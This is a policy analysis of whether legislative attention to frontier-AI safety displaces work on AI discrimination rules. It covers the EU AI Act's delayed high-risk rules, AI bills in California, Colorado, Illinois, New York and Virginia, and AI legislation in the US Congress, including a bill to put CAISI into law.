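| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
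| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None: added in 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

The delay will also leave more products outside the high-risk rules. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the original date, it would have had to start selling the tool by August 2026 to qualify for the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030, but those sold only to private employers do not.

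Developers whose general-purpose models were on the market before August 2, 2025 also have extra time to comply, until August 2, 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*. But that grace period was in the original law and ends on a fixed date.

### Late standards and missing authorities

In the introductory text of the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's legislators blame the delay on standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities all being late. The standards matter because the high-risk duties are general. For example, the supplier of a hiring tool must look for biases likely to lead to discrimination, but needs to know which tests are good enough. European standardisation organisations write the standards that supply this technical detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty.

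In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Hanane Taidi, who heads a trade association for testing companies, said that countries could not approve testing bodies until they had their authorities in place. This is a serious obstacle for makers of medical devices, because the devices often need an outside test before sale. Hiring tools don't need one, so their suppliers could have complied even in a country with no approved testing body, though nobody there would have checked whether they had.

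The rules that kept their dates suggest that missing standards did more than missing authorities to delay the high-risk rules. National authorities also enforce the duty to label deepfakes against most companies, yet legislators let that duty take effect in August 2026. Austria still had no authority that week, according to *Grüne/Zorba* (2026), an APA-OTS press release from the opposition Greens, who blamed a year of arguments over who should be responsible. If missing authorities had been enough to justify a postponement, the labelling duty should have been postponed too.

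Companies depended less on technical standards to comply with the rules whose deadlines had not changed. Model developers could rely on a code of practice, and Politis reported that more than 180 organisations had signed another code on transparency for AI-generated content. Suppliers of high-risk systems, however, were still waiting for their standards.

The Commission's first draft also tied the delay to the standards. The rules would have applied to high-risk uses six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other suitable tools were ready, and to products after 12 months. In that draft, the dates now in the law were only the latest possible start dates. If the Commission had wanted to keep its staff free for frontier models, it would have had little reason to propose that the high-risk rules could apply sooner.

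The Council and the Parliament replaced this system with fixed dates. The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes a warning, in an opinion on the proposal, that movable deadlines could undermine legal certainty and affect fundamental rights. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but suppliers will not have to comply before December 2027 even if the standards arrive much earlier.

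### How much did industry influence the delay?

Companies had a problem because the standards were late, but that doesn't explain why the EU chose to solve it by postponing the rules. During the European Commission's consultation in autumn 2025, several business representatives asked for the high-risk rules to apply later, while campaign groups and members of the public opposed a delay. Small businesses asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. The Commission could have provided more help and kept the original dates, although it could not have finished the missing standards by itself.

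*AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, says the association had led industry calls to simplify the act since early 2025. EU leaders were also pressing the Commission to reduce the burden on companies. The Commission estimated that the amendments could save businesses up to €429.5 million a year, including €68 million to €204 million from applying the high-risk rules later. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

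The final law gave business groups some of what they wanted. Legislators chose the exact dates that CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, had asked for. Those dates were already in the Commission's proposal as the latest possible ones, so the match is weak evidence of influence. Telecoms companies wanted a longer delay, until a year after the standards were ready, but did not get it.

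Industry more clearly got what it wanted on machinery. In March 2026 several business organisations asked legislators to deal with AI in regulated products through each sector's own laws. The final law did this for machinery, exempting it from the AI Act's main high-risk duties and requiring the Commission to add equivalent duties to machinery law by August 2028.

Campaigners saw the whole package as deregulation. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argued that the European Commission's changes went far beyond the "targeted modification" it had promised, and objected to the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying, called the package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". An adviser at Amnesty International warned that people would be less protected from harmful AI systems. They objected to weaker rules for companies, not to the AI Office's work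 on frontier models.

The delay also had supporters who weren't lobbying for large companies. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE considered the extra time reasonable, and the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups supported tying the dates to the standards. The most likely explanation is that the standards were late and the Commission, already committed to reducing costs for business, was willing to delay the rules because of it.

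### Did work on model rules delay the high-risk rules?

Critics could point out that the AI Office was also short of staff, yet legislators did not postpone its powers over models. Legislators seem to have been more willing to let a weak regulator start enforcing rules on frontier models than on high-risk systems.

The high-risk duties had not yet begun, but model developers had been under theirs since August 2025, so only the enforcement powers were new in 2026. Delaying those powers would have made it harder to enforce duties that already applied. The rules for model developers also apply to relatively few companies, and several of the largest had already signed the code of practice.

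The most plausible case of work on frontier models displacing work on high-risk systems is the Commission's guidance. The AI Office was responsible for helping companies understand both sets of rules, and the duties for models came first in the original timetable. Staff who could work on either had good reason to finish the guidance on models first, and doing so may have delayed some of the guidance on high-risk systems such as hiring tools.

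The Digital Omnibus does not mention such a choice, but that is only modest evidence against it, because legislators would be unlikely to give the Commission's priorities as an official reason for a delay. The stronger objection is that the AI Office does not write the technical standards. Even if all its staff had worked on high-risk guidance throughout 2025, the standards would still have been late and many countries would have had no authorities.

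Legislators' time is easier to trace. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on November 19, 2025, and the law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The European Parliament assigned the main work to its committees on the internal market and civil liberties, and three other committees gave opinions. They spent much of that time on high-risk systems and on a new ban on sexual images made without consent, which the Commission had not proposed. Present-harm policy therefore received plenty of legislative time, though some of it went into delaying its rules.

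DIGITALEUROPE complained that the August deadline distorted the debate. It wanted legislators to settle the delay quickly and then consider whether the act worked in practice. That suggests a different competition for legislators' time, between postponing the high-risk rules and improving them.

Work on the high-risk rules has continued since the delay. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission published a draft form for assessing how a high-risk system might affect people's fundamental rights. The draft is open for comment until January 15, 2027. Also in November, national officials on the AI Board compared their experience of market surveillance. Meanwhile, supporters of the frontier-risk agenda were asking EU leaders to fully enforce the rules for AI models and to build the capacity to check developers' claims.

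The Digital Omnibus has also added to the work due before December 2027. By August 1, 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on how the AI Act fits with product laws, and by September 2, guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale. It must also ask the standardisation organisations for more documents to help companies comply with both the AI Act and product laws. Those organisations may need some of the same experts to finish the overdue standards for high-risk systems.

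## Do frontier-model bills crowd out discrimination bills in US states?

US state legislatures are a clearer test than Parliament or the EU of whether the two kinds of bill compete for lawmakers' time, because several have considered both under strict deadlines. In California, Colorado, Illinois, New York and Virginia, automated-decision bills have struggled whether or not lawmakers were also considering a frontier-model bill. The critics' best cases for crowding out are California and New York in 2025, when each state enacted a frontier-model bill but not a broad bill against AI discrimination.

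### Why time runs short in California

California's legislature sits for longer than most, from January until late summer. Colorado's constitution limits a regular session to 120 days, and Virginia's legislature usually meets for 60 days in even-numbered years and about 46 in odd ones. In election years, California's constitution requires legislators to pass most bills by August 31, according to the California Budget Center. In other years, legislative leaders choose the deadline, typically in September.

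A bill has to clear several stages by then. In each house, a policy committee examines its content and a fiscal committee its cost before the full house votes. If the second house changes the bill, the first has to approve the changes in a "concurrence" vote. The California State Assembly's *2026 Legislative Calendar* (2026) gave fiscal committees until May 15 to deal with bills from their own house, and each house until May 29 to pass them. GovBuddy, a website on state legislation, lists summer deadlines of July 2 for policy committees, August 14 for fiscal committees and August 21 for floor amendments. The last two weeks of August were almost entirely for floor votes. California also requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before the last vote, so a late compromise uses up three of the remaining days.

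California's fiscal committees set aside expensive bills in a "suspense file" and decide on many of them at a single hearing. In 2026 a bill on state agencies' use of automated decisions, SB 1248, passed a policy committee 9–0. The Senate Appropriations Committee then put it on the suspense file and held it there on May 14, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248*. This stage is likely to be harder for automated-decision bills than for frontier-model bills, because complying with a law that covers agencies and courts can cost the state a lot, while a frontier-model law puts most of its duties on a few companies.

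Legislators can also introduce only a limited number of bills. In December 2024 their leaders cut the maximum to 35 per member for each two-year session, from 50 in the Assembly and 40 in the Senate. Robert Rivas, the Assembly speaker, gave the reason that "our time and energy here are limited" (CalMatters, 2024). Legislators introduced 2,350 bills in 2025 and 1,798 in 2026, according to the California Globe. The total of 4,148 is close to the 4,200 that 120 members could introduce at 35 each. Some were probably committee or budget bills outside the limit, but members evidently used most of their allowance. A legislator who sponsors a frontier-model bill can therefore introduce one fewer bill on other subjects, but still has 34 left.

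A missed deadline doesn't prove that a bill failed for lack of time, because legislative leaders who dislike a bill can let the deadline pass instead of voting it down. After 11:15 p.m. on August 31, 2026, the Senate voted 40 to 0 for a bill to encourage condominium construction. The Assembly had to approve the Senate's changes by midnight and never voted. Christopher (2026), in *Why a bill to juice condo construction died*, reported that trial lawyers and many homeowners' associations had opposed the bill all year, and that its author, Buffy Wicks, said the Senate had "held" it.

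California's governor cannot kill a finished bill by being too busy to act on it, because a bill he neither signs nor vetoes becomes law anyway, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). His workload is heavy: the legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom 917 bills in 2025, according to CalChamber's *Legislative Year Ends with Strong Finish for Business* (2025). That workload can still delay negotiations over what a bill should contain.

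### What happened to the bills

The table shows what happened to the main bills. A dash means that the state made no major decision on that kind of bill that year.

| State and year | Frontier-model bills | Automated-decision bills |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Governor vetoed SB 1047 | Author withdrew AB 2930 |
| California, 2025 | Governor signed SB 53 | Governor vetoed SB 7; author postponed AB 1018 |
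| California, 2026 | Governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, on voluntary audits | Governor signed SB 947; AB 1018 got no final vote |
| New York, 2025 | Governor signed the RAISE Act | The New York AI Act did not become law |
| Illinois, 2024 | – | Governor signed HB 3773 |
| Illinois, 2026 | Governor signed SB 315 | – |
| Colorado, 2024 | – | Governor signed SB 24-205 |
| Colorado, 2025 | – | Legislators postponed SB 24-205 |
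| Colorado, 2026 | – | SB 26-189 replaced it with a narrower law |
| Virginia, 2025 | – | Governor vetoed HB 2094 |

California's two audit laws of 2026 are only loosely frontier-model laws. One creates a registry of AI auditors, and the other sets up a process for approving independent organisations that assess the risks of large AI models (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, 2026). Both support a voluntary system instead of putting duties on developers. The registry could also help someone who needs an auditor for a hiring tool.

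### California's broad discrimination bill

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has tried since 2023 to pass a general law on automated decisions. Her first attempt failed before Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the state's first major frontier-model bill, so the frontier-risk agenda can't explain that failure.

Bauer-Kahan's 2024 version, AB 2930, would have outlawed discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance, health care and other sectors, with fines of $25,000 per violation. Developers would have had to assess their systems' effects and send the results to the state's Civil Rights Department. On August 15 the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed the bill to employment. KQED reported that Bauer-Kahan then withdrew it, planning to return with a stronger one. State regulators were already drafting rules on AI in employment, so the narrowed bill would have added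 less than the original.

The Senate had time to vote on AB 2930 before the session ended. On August 28, senators voted 31 to 9 to suspend Joint Rule 61, which sets the legislature's deadlines, and amended the bill again the same day, according to Plural Policy. But on August 31, Senator Tom Umberg had it moved to the inactive file, according to CalMatters' *AB 2930*.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied on both AB 2930 and SB 1047, but opposition to AB 2930 extended far beyond the AI industry. Nearly 100 companies opposed it, including the insurer Blue Shield of California, the drug company Pfizer and the dating app Bumble. Any company that uses software to screen applicants or set insurance terms has a reason to resist an automated-decision bill, but few of these companies will ever train a frontier model.

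Bauer-Kahan returned in 2025 with AB 1018. It would have required businesses and public agencies to tell people when an automated system helped make an important decision about them, and given them the right to have errors corrected within 30 days. The bill passed the Assembly by 50 votes to 16 and two Senate committees by 11 to 2 and 5 to 2, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025). In September, just before the legislature adjourned, she postponed it to 2026.

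CalMatters (2025) reported that delaying AB 1018, California's AI anti-discrimination bill, would allow more time to talk to the governor and more than 70 opponents. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan called the delay a commitment to "getting this critical legislation right" and pointed to strong support in both houses. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the industry's concerns helped stop the bill. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a sponsor of the bill, said she had seen more lobbyists trying to kill it that week than she had seen for any other AI bill.

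Cost was another obstacle. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, estimated that the bill would cost the state up to $300 million a year and warned that courts might no longer be able to use software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), the council said it shared the bill's aims but opposed it unless amended. Legislative staff also expected costs in the hundreds of millions. Yet the state's technology department had concluded that no state agency used high-risk automated systems, in which case the bill should have cost agencies, at least, little.

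LAist reported that a late climate and energy package also took up much of the legislature's attention in the final days of the 2025 session, and that other measures ran out of time. The legislature passed SB 53 during those same days. If AB 1018 lost floor time to another subject, the climate package is a more likely cause than SB 53, on which legislators had already reached a compromise.

AB 1018 then sat in the inactive file for eleven months. It had already cleared its committees, so it needed only a Senate vote and an Assembly vote to concur in the Senate's amendments. The Senate took it up again on August 21, 2026, ten days before the deadline, according to FastDemocracy.

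By then the bill was much weaker. *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), from OCBC, a business group in Orange County, reports that the new version left out the detailed impact assessments and outside audits, no longer covered several uses in education, and limited most rights to people who received an unfavourable decision. OCBC welcomed the changes but still opposed the bill because it would expose employers and developers to lawsuits.

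Senators amended AB 1018 again on August 28. Under the 72-hour rule, that left only the last day, August 31, for both votes, and neither took place. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the bill as dead for missing the deadline, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) has no entry for it on August 31.

That summary runs to 22 pages, so the legislature was busy. But it also shows that the Senate passed a workplace surveillance bill that day by 28 votes to 5, and another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, on 3D-printed guns, by 29 to 10. The Assembly approved the Senate's changes to both. Time was short, but someone still had to decide which bills would get a vote, and nobody has publicly explained why AB 1018 didn't get one.

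Most of the day's other technology bills addressed present harms. They included rules for customer service chatbots and restrictions on children's use of online platforms. If legislators left AB 1018 out to make room for a related bill, that bill was more likely one of these than a frontier-model bill.

### How Colorado weakened its law

Colorado, unlike California, passed a broad law against AI discrimination, but repealed it before it took effect. SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in important decisions. Legislators had been working to revise it ever since, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. They first postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed it.

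Colorado's new AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. Its requirements apply when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about someone, and mainly concern transparency, record-keeping and consumer rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The biggest change, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), is that the new law focuses on giving notice, while the old one required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination.

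The 2024 law would have required lenders to look for and manage problems such as software that scores Black applicants too harshly. The new law lets an applicant learn that software influenced the decision, but the lender's duty to look for a pattern of bias is much weaker. A single applicant may find unequal treatment hard to see, as the disparate-impact cases show.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to growing worries about overregulation, which led to a bipartisan committee whose recommendations the new law follows. It links them to the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its rules for high-risk AI.

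A federal judge added pressure by temporarily blocking the old law on April 27, 2026, and Colorado's attorney general had confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer while the state prepared the replacement, according to Lowenstein Sandler. None of these accounts mentions a frontier-model bill. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) counted three states with frontier laws that July, and Colorado was not among them.

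Colorado's legislators returned to AI discrimination in every session after 2024, but they used the time to reduce what companies had to do. Counting hours or hearings would therefore make the present-harm agenda look misleadingly strong.

### Sessions with and without a frontier-model bill

Virginia is the simplest test because no major frontier-model bill competed with HB 2094, which would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to guard against discrimination. The legislature passed the bill in early 2025, in a session of only about a month and a half, so a lack of legislative time did not stop it. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March, arguing that it would burden businesses and discourage new jobs. Business groups made the same objection in California and Colorado.

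Illinois has passed both a discrimination law and a frontier-model law. The discrimination law, HB 3773, was signed by Governor JB Pritzker in August 2024 and took effect in January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion. In May 2026, the Illinois House voted unanimously for the frontier-model bill, SB 315 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). Pritzker signed it on July 6.

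Illinois shows that an earlier success for one agenda need not end a state's interest in AI. It does not show that a legislature can handle both agendas in one crowded month, because the two laws came two years apart. The discrimination law was also narrower than Bauer-Kahan's bills or Colorado's original act, since it covered only employment and amended an existing civil rights law. The frontier law needed less new drafting because other states had already done some of it. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, noted that it builds on the laws of California and New York.

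In California in 2024, the frontier-model bill SB 1047 and the discrimination bill AB 2930 both failed, as did a bill on labelling AI-generated content. A European Union official based in San Francisco had encouraged the legislators behind all three, and told CalMatters that together the bills would achieve most of what the EU's AI Act set out to do. If frontier-model bills succeeded at the expense of discrimination bills, SB 1047's defeat should have helped AB 2930, but the Senate had already stripped down AB 2930 before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

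New York in 2025 fits the critics' claim better. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, while the New York AI Act, which would have let people sue over discrimination by AI, did not become law. Legislators considered both bills in the same session, which normally ends in June. But many bills stall in Albany each year, and the RAISE Act covers a small number of large developers, while the New York AI Act would have exposed a much wider range of companies to private lawsuits. That would have made it hard to pass even if no other bills had competed for legislators' time.

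California in 2025 looks similar in that SB 53 was signed and two automated-decision bills were defeated or delayed, but the legislature did find time to pass one of the two. SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, weakened it in the last days of the session by removing workers' right to appeal and a ban on predicting their political beliefs or emotional state. Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13.

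In his veto message, which Ogletree Deakins quotes, Newsom said that unregulated use of these systems could harm workers. But he objected to "overly broad restrictions" and said the bill did not address misuse directly. According to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), he also thought forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency partly covered the problem.

A year later McNerney tried again with SB 947, and Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. The law bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other state has such a ban. If an employer relies primarily on an automated system, a human has to corroborate the result. CalChamber, which represents Californian businesses, complained that the bill's definitions were too broad,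 much as Newsom had about SB 7.

The governor's political position had changed more than the bill's subject. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that union leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of the nine. Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, counts a separate law on workplace surveillance tools, AB 1883, among the year's successes. California enacted its audit laws in the same session, so both agendas advanced once the present-harm side had a powerful ally.

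### Did anyone describe a choice?

Some advocates have said that frontier-model bills crowd out discrimination bills, mostly by drawing attention away from them. In 2024 Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told CalMatters that California's SB 1047 showed lawmakers were focusing too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination. She said the bill "got the most noise for God knows what reason". She would rather lawmakers had considered banning facial recognition in criminal investigations and setting standards for potentially discriminatory technology that government contractors use.

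Hanna was probably right about the noise around SB 1047, which drew in members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who opposed it. But AB 2930 was far enough along to get a floor vote, and Hanna named no bill that legislators had put aside to deal with SB 1047. Her complaint best fits proposals that never reached a committee, such as the ban on facial recognition.

Deborah Raji, the auditing researcher who had criticised the "sci-fi narrative" in 2023, came closer in 2025 to describing a choice between policy agendas. When Bauer-Kahan postponed AB 1018, Raji told CalMatters it was disappointing that the bill "isn't the priority for AI policy folks at this time", but she did not say what the priority was. She also attributed the delay partly to corporate influence, similar to what she had encountered while helping to write a report on generative AI for the state.

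Gordon, whose organisation, TechEquity, had lobbied hard for AB 2930, disagreed with Hanna. She thought the bill's failure left "gaping holes" in the state's regulation, but welcomed the legislature's approval of SB 1047 as important progress. TechEquity had as much reason as anyone to complain if a frontier-model bill had crowded out its own. Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, which campaigns against the development of dangerous AI, was also pleased that so many kinds of AI bill had passed that year.

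The sponsors did not treat the bills as rivals either. In July 2025 Wiener, the author of both SB 1047 and SB 53, voted for AB 1018, a discrimination bill, in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Two months later, on the weekend SB 53 passed, he asked the Senate to move AB 1018 to the inactive file, according to CalMatters' *AB 1018*. Bauer-Kahan had already announced the pause herself, and a member of the Assembly needs a senator to make such a request, so his request does not show that he wanted the bill shelved.

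McNerney and Bauer-Kahan worked on both agendas at once in 2026. In June, Webster (2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*) reported that they had joined forces on the audit bills. McNerney was also steering SB 947 through the legislature, and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 was still waiting in the Senate.

In California, displacement is most plausible in legislators' staff time. A legislator has a small staff, and the hours that Bauer-Kahan's aides spent on the audit registry were not available for negotiating with opponents of AB 1018 or for the bill on 3D-printed guns. No published diary or staff account shows what the aides would otherwise have done. McNerney's success with SB 947 suggests that a sponsor could carry an audit bill and still pass an automated-decision bill in the same summer.

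When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that it singled out the largest models without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He was using a present-harm concern to reject a frontier-model bill, but a year later he also vetoed SB 7, a present-harm bill, because he considered its restrictions on employers' use of AI too broad. A governor can reject both kinds of bill on separate grounds without choosing between them.

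### Does a frontier law let politicians claim they have dealt with AI?

Frontier-model laws might set back present-harm bills without taking any legislative time from them. Voters want action on AI, and a governor who signs a law against catastrophic risks can claim to have acted. Such a law covers few companies and costs the state little. The governor can then veto a broader, more expensive bill with less political risk, because nobody can easily accuse them of ignoring AI.

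Newsom's decisions in autumn 2025 fit this account. He signed SB 53 on September 29 and vetoed SB 7 two weeks later. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 before he signed it, in part by removing safety and liability provisions. Those changes made it even easier politically for him to claim leadership on AI by signing the bill.

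But pressure for other AI laws rose in California after the state passed SB 53, its frontier law, whereas the argument predicts that it should have fallen. The unions returned in 2026 with a list of nine bills and won seven. Newsom also didn't need SB 53 as cover for vetoes, since he had vetoed union-backed restrictions on driverless trucks before California had any frontier law. Illinois passed its discrimination law before its frontier law, and Pritzker would have had little reason to sign the second if one AI law satisfied voters' demand for action.

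A frontier law can also make later laws easier to pass, as New York's and California's did for Illinois, but the later laws are mostly other frontier laws, which weakens this as an argument against crowding out. Virginia and Connecticut have audit laws resembling California's, according to WilmerHale, yet Virginians still lack the protections in HB 2094. Progress on auditing would advance present-harm policy only if states used the auditors to examine hiring, lending and housing tools as well as large models.

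There is better evidence that narrower measures on the same subject take the place of a broad discrimination law than that frontier-model bills do. When Newsom vetoed SB 7, he pointed to the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, not to SB 53. In 2024 senators offered Bauer-Kahan a bill limited to employment, and she chose to have no law instead. SB 947 now protects Californian workers from dismissal by software, but it does not cover tenants rejected by a scoring program. Opponents of the next broad bill will be able to argue that the state has already acted.

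## Does the US Congress have time for both agendas?

Congress passed a present-harm AI law in 2025, but by late November 2026 it had not passed a frontier-model bill. The opposite outcome would be more likely if frontier risk were crowding out present harms. But the 2025 law deals with intimate images, and Congress has left most new rules on AI discrimination to the states. It has also repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws, which could undo some of the gains made on both agendas.

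### How a bill reaches a vote

Congressional committees divide their work by subject. In the House, the Science Committee handles NIST, which includes CAISI, the Education and Workforce Committee handles job discrimination, and the Energy and Commerce Committee handles consumer protection. A bill on testing AI models and a bill on hiring software can therefore advance in the same week without using the same committee's time.

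Committees also compete to lead on a subject. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that disputes over jurisdiction were slowing AI bills. Months of hearings had produced no consensus. In June 2026, just after Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a broad draft, House majority leader Steve Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation instead, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). A frontier-model bill can therefore be delayed by a competing bill on the same subject.

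Bills from all the committees then compete for time on the floor, where the majority party's leaders control the schedule. Uncontroversial bills need little floor time. The House can "suspend the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes but requires a two-thirds majority, and the Senate can pass a bill in minutes if no senator objects. A contested bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate, and this process can take most of a week. If the Senate had one free week before a recess, an automated-decision bill and a frontier-model bill would compete for it with each other and with unrelated bills, such as a farm bill.

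Congress used expedited procedures to pass the Take It Down Act, the present-harm law of 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI deepfakes, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote in February 2025. The House suspended its rules and passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May. It took so little floor time that it can hardly have delayed any other AI bill.

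The Senate passed an earlier version of the act in December 2024, and congressional leaders put it into a large spending bill that month. They dropped it when they cut the spending bill down, and it expired with that Congress. Members often try to attach their proposals to "must-pass" bills like this one, mainly the yearly spending and defence bills, because a proposal inside another bill needs no floor time of its own, though it does need the consent of the few leaders who negotiate the final text. The defence act for 2026 included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

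### The main AI bills of 2025 and 2026

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table lists some of the most important bills on each agenda.

| Agenda | Bill | What it does or would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-harm | Take It Down Act | Bans publishing intimate images without consent | Became law in May 2025 |
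| Present-harm | More than a dozen bills on children's online safety | Require disclosures or age checks, some of them for AI chatbots | A House subcommittee approved them in December 2025 |
| Present-harm | Algorithmic Accountability Act | Make companies assess the effects of automated decisions | Introduced in 2025 |
| Present-harm | Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Have NIST develop voluntary standards for labelling AI-generated content | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
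| Frontier-risk | AI Security and Innovation Act | Write CAISI into law | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Frontier-risk | Great American AI Act | Put safety duties on large developers and override some state laws | Draft released in June 2026 |
| Frontier-risk | FRONTIER Act | Set national rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Frontier-risk | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI | Introduced, no floor vote by September 2026 |
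| Frontier-risk | Lieu–Moran bill | Require a "kill switch" and let the government order shutdowns | No floor vote by September 2026 |

The Algorithmic Accountability Act is the closest federal counterpart to the broad discrimination bills in California and Colorado. Senator Ron Wyden first introduced it in 2019, years before Congress had any frontier-model bills, and reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Attention to frontier risk can't explain the early failures. It could in theory have made the later ones more likely, but the frontier-model bills stalled as well.

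Republican leaders in the Senate gave a shortage of time as one reason AI legislation was unlikely to advance. In September 2026 John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not see an AI solution "to the point that it's going to have a vote", citing the tight timeline and other legislative priorities. The majority leader, John Thune, was writing an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but doubted that it would make any progress "with everything going on right now". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), which reported both remarks, does not suggest that either man was trying to leave time for a bill on discrimination or fraud.

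They also faced opposition from the president and the House speaker, so an extra week in the calendar would be unlikely to help either agenda. The speaker, Mike Johnson, said that week that AI companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that Tuesday, despite the public alarm.

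### The bill to write CAISI into law

The executive branch set up CAISI, so a future administration could close it without asking Congress. Obernolte and four other members introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on June 18 to give CAISI a basis in law. A week later, the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously.

The House Science Committee's revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. It would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation and let it hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules. The centre would have no power to regulate, and the law would expire after five years.

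One clause would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a company gave CAISI to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer told CAISI about a flaw in a model that also ran a hiring tool, the EEOC might have to discover the flaw by itself. The clause would encourage companies to cooperate with voluntary testing, but it would make spending on CAISI less likely to also support enforcement against present harms.

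Obernolte considered $20 million a year too little. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed, Roll Call reported. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* instead attributes the $20 million limit to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, citing two people familiar with the talks. In either case, the obstacle to the larger sum was money rather than legislative time. The White House had already requested $28 million for CAISI in 2027, more than the bill would authorize.

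The $100 million figure also appears in Obernolte's broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would authorize that amount every year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In July he told a hearing that CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If Congress appropriated the full $100 million, CAISI would gain about $90 million over its 2026 maximum, more than the $55.9 million that House appropriators want to cut from the EEOC. That would make CAISI a much more plausible rival to the EEOC for money under their shared spending ceiling.

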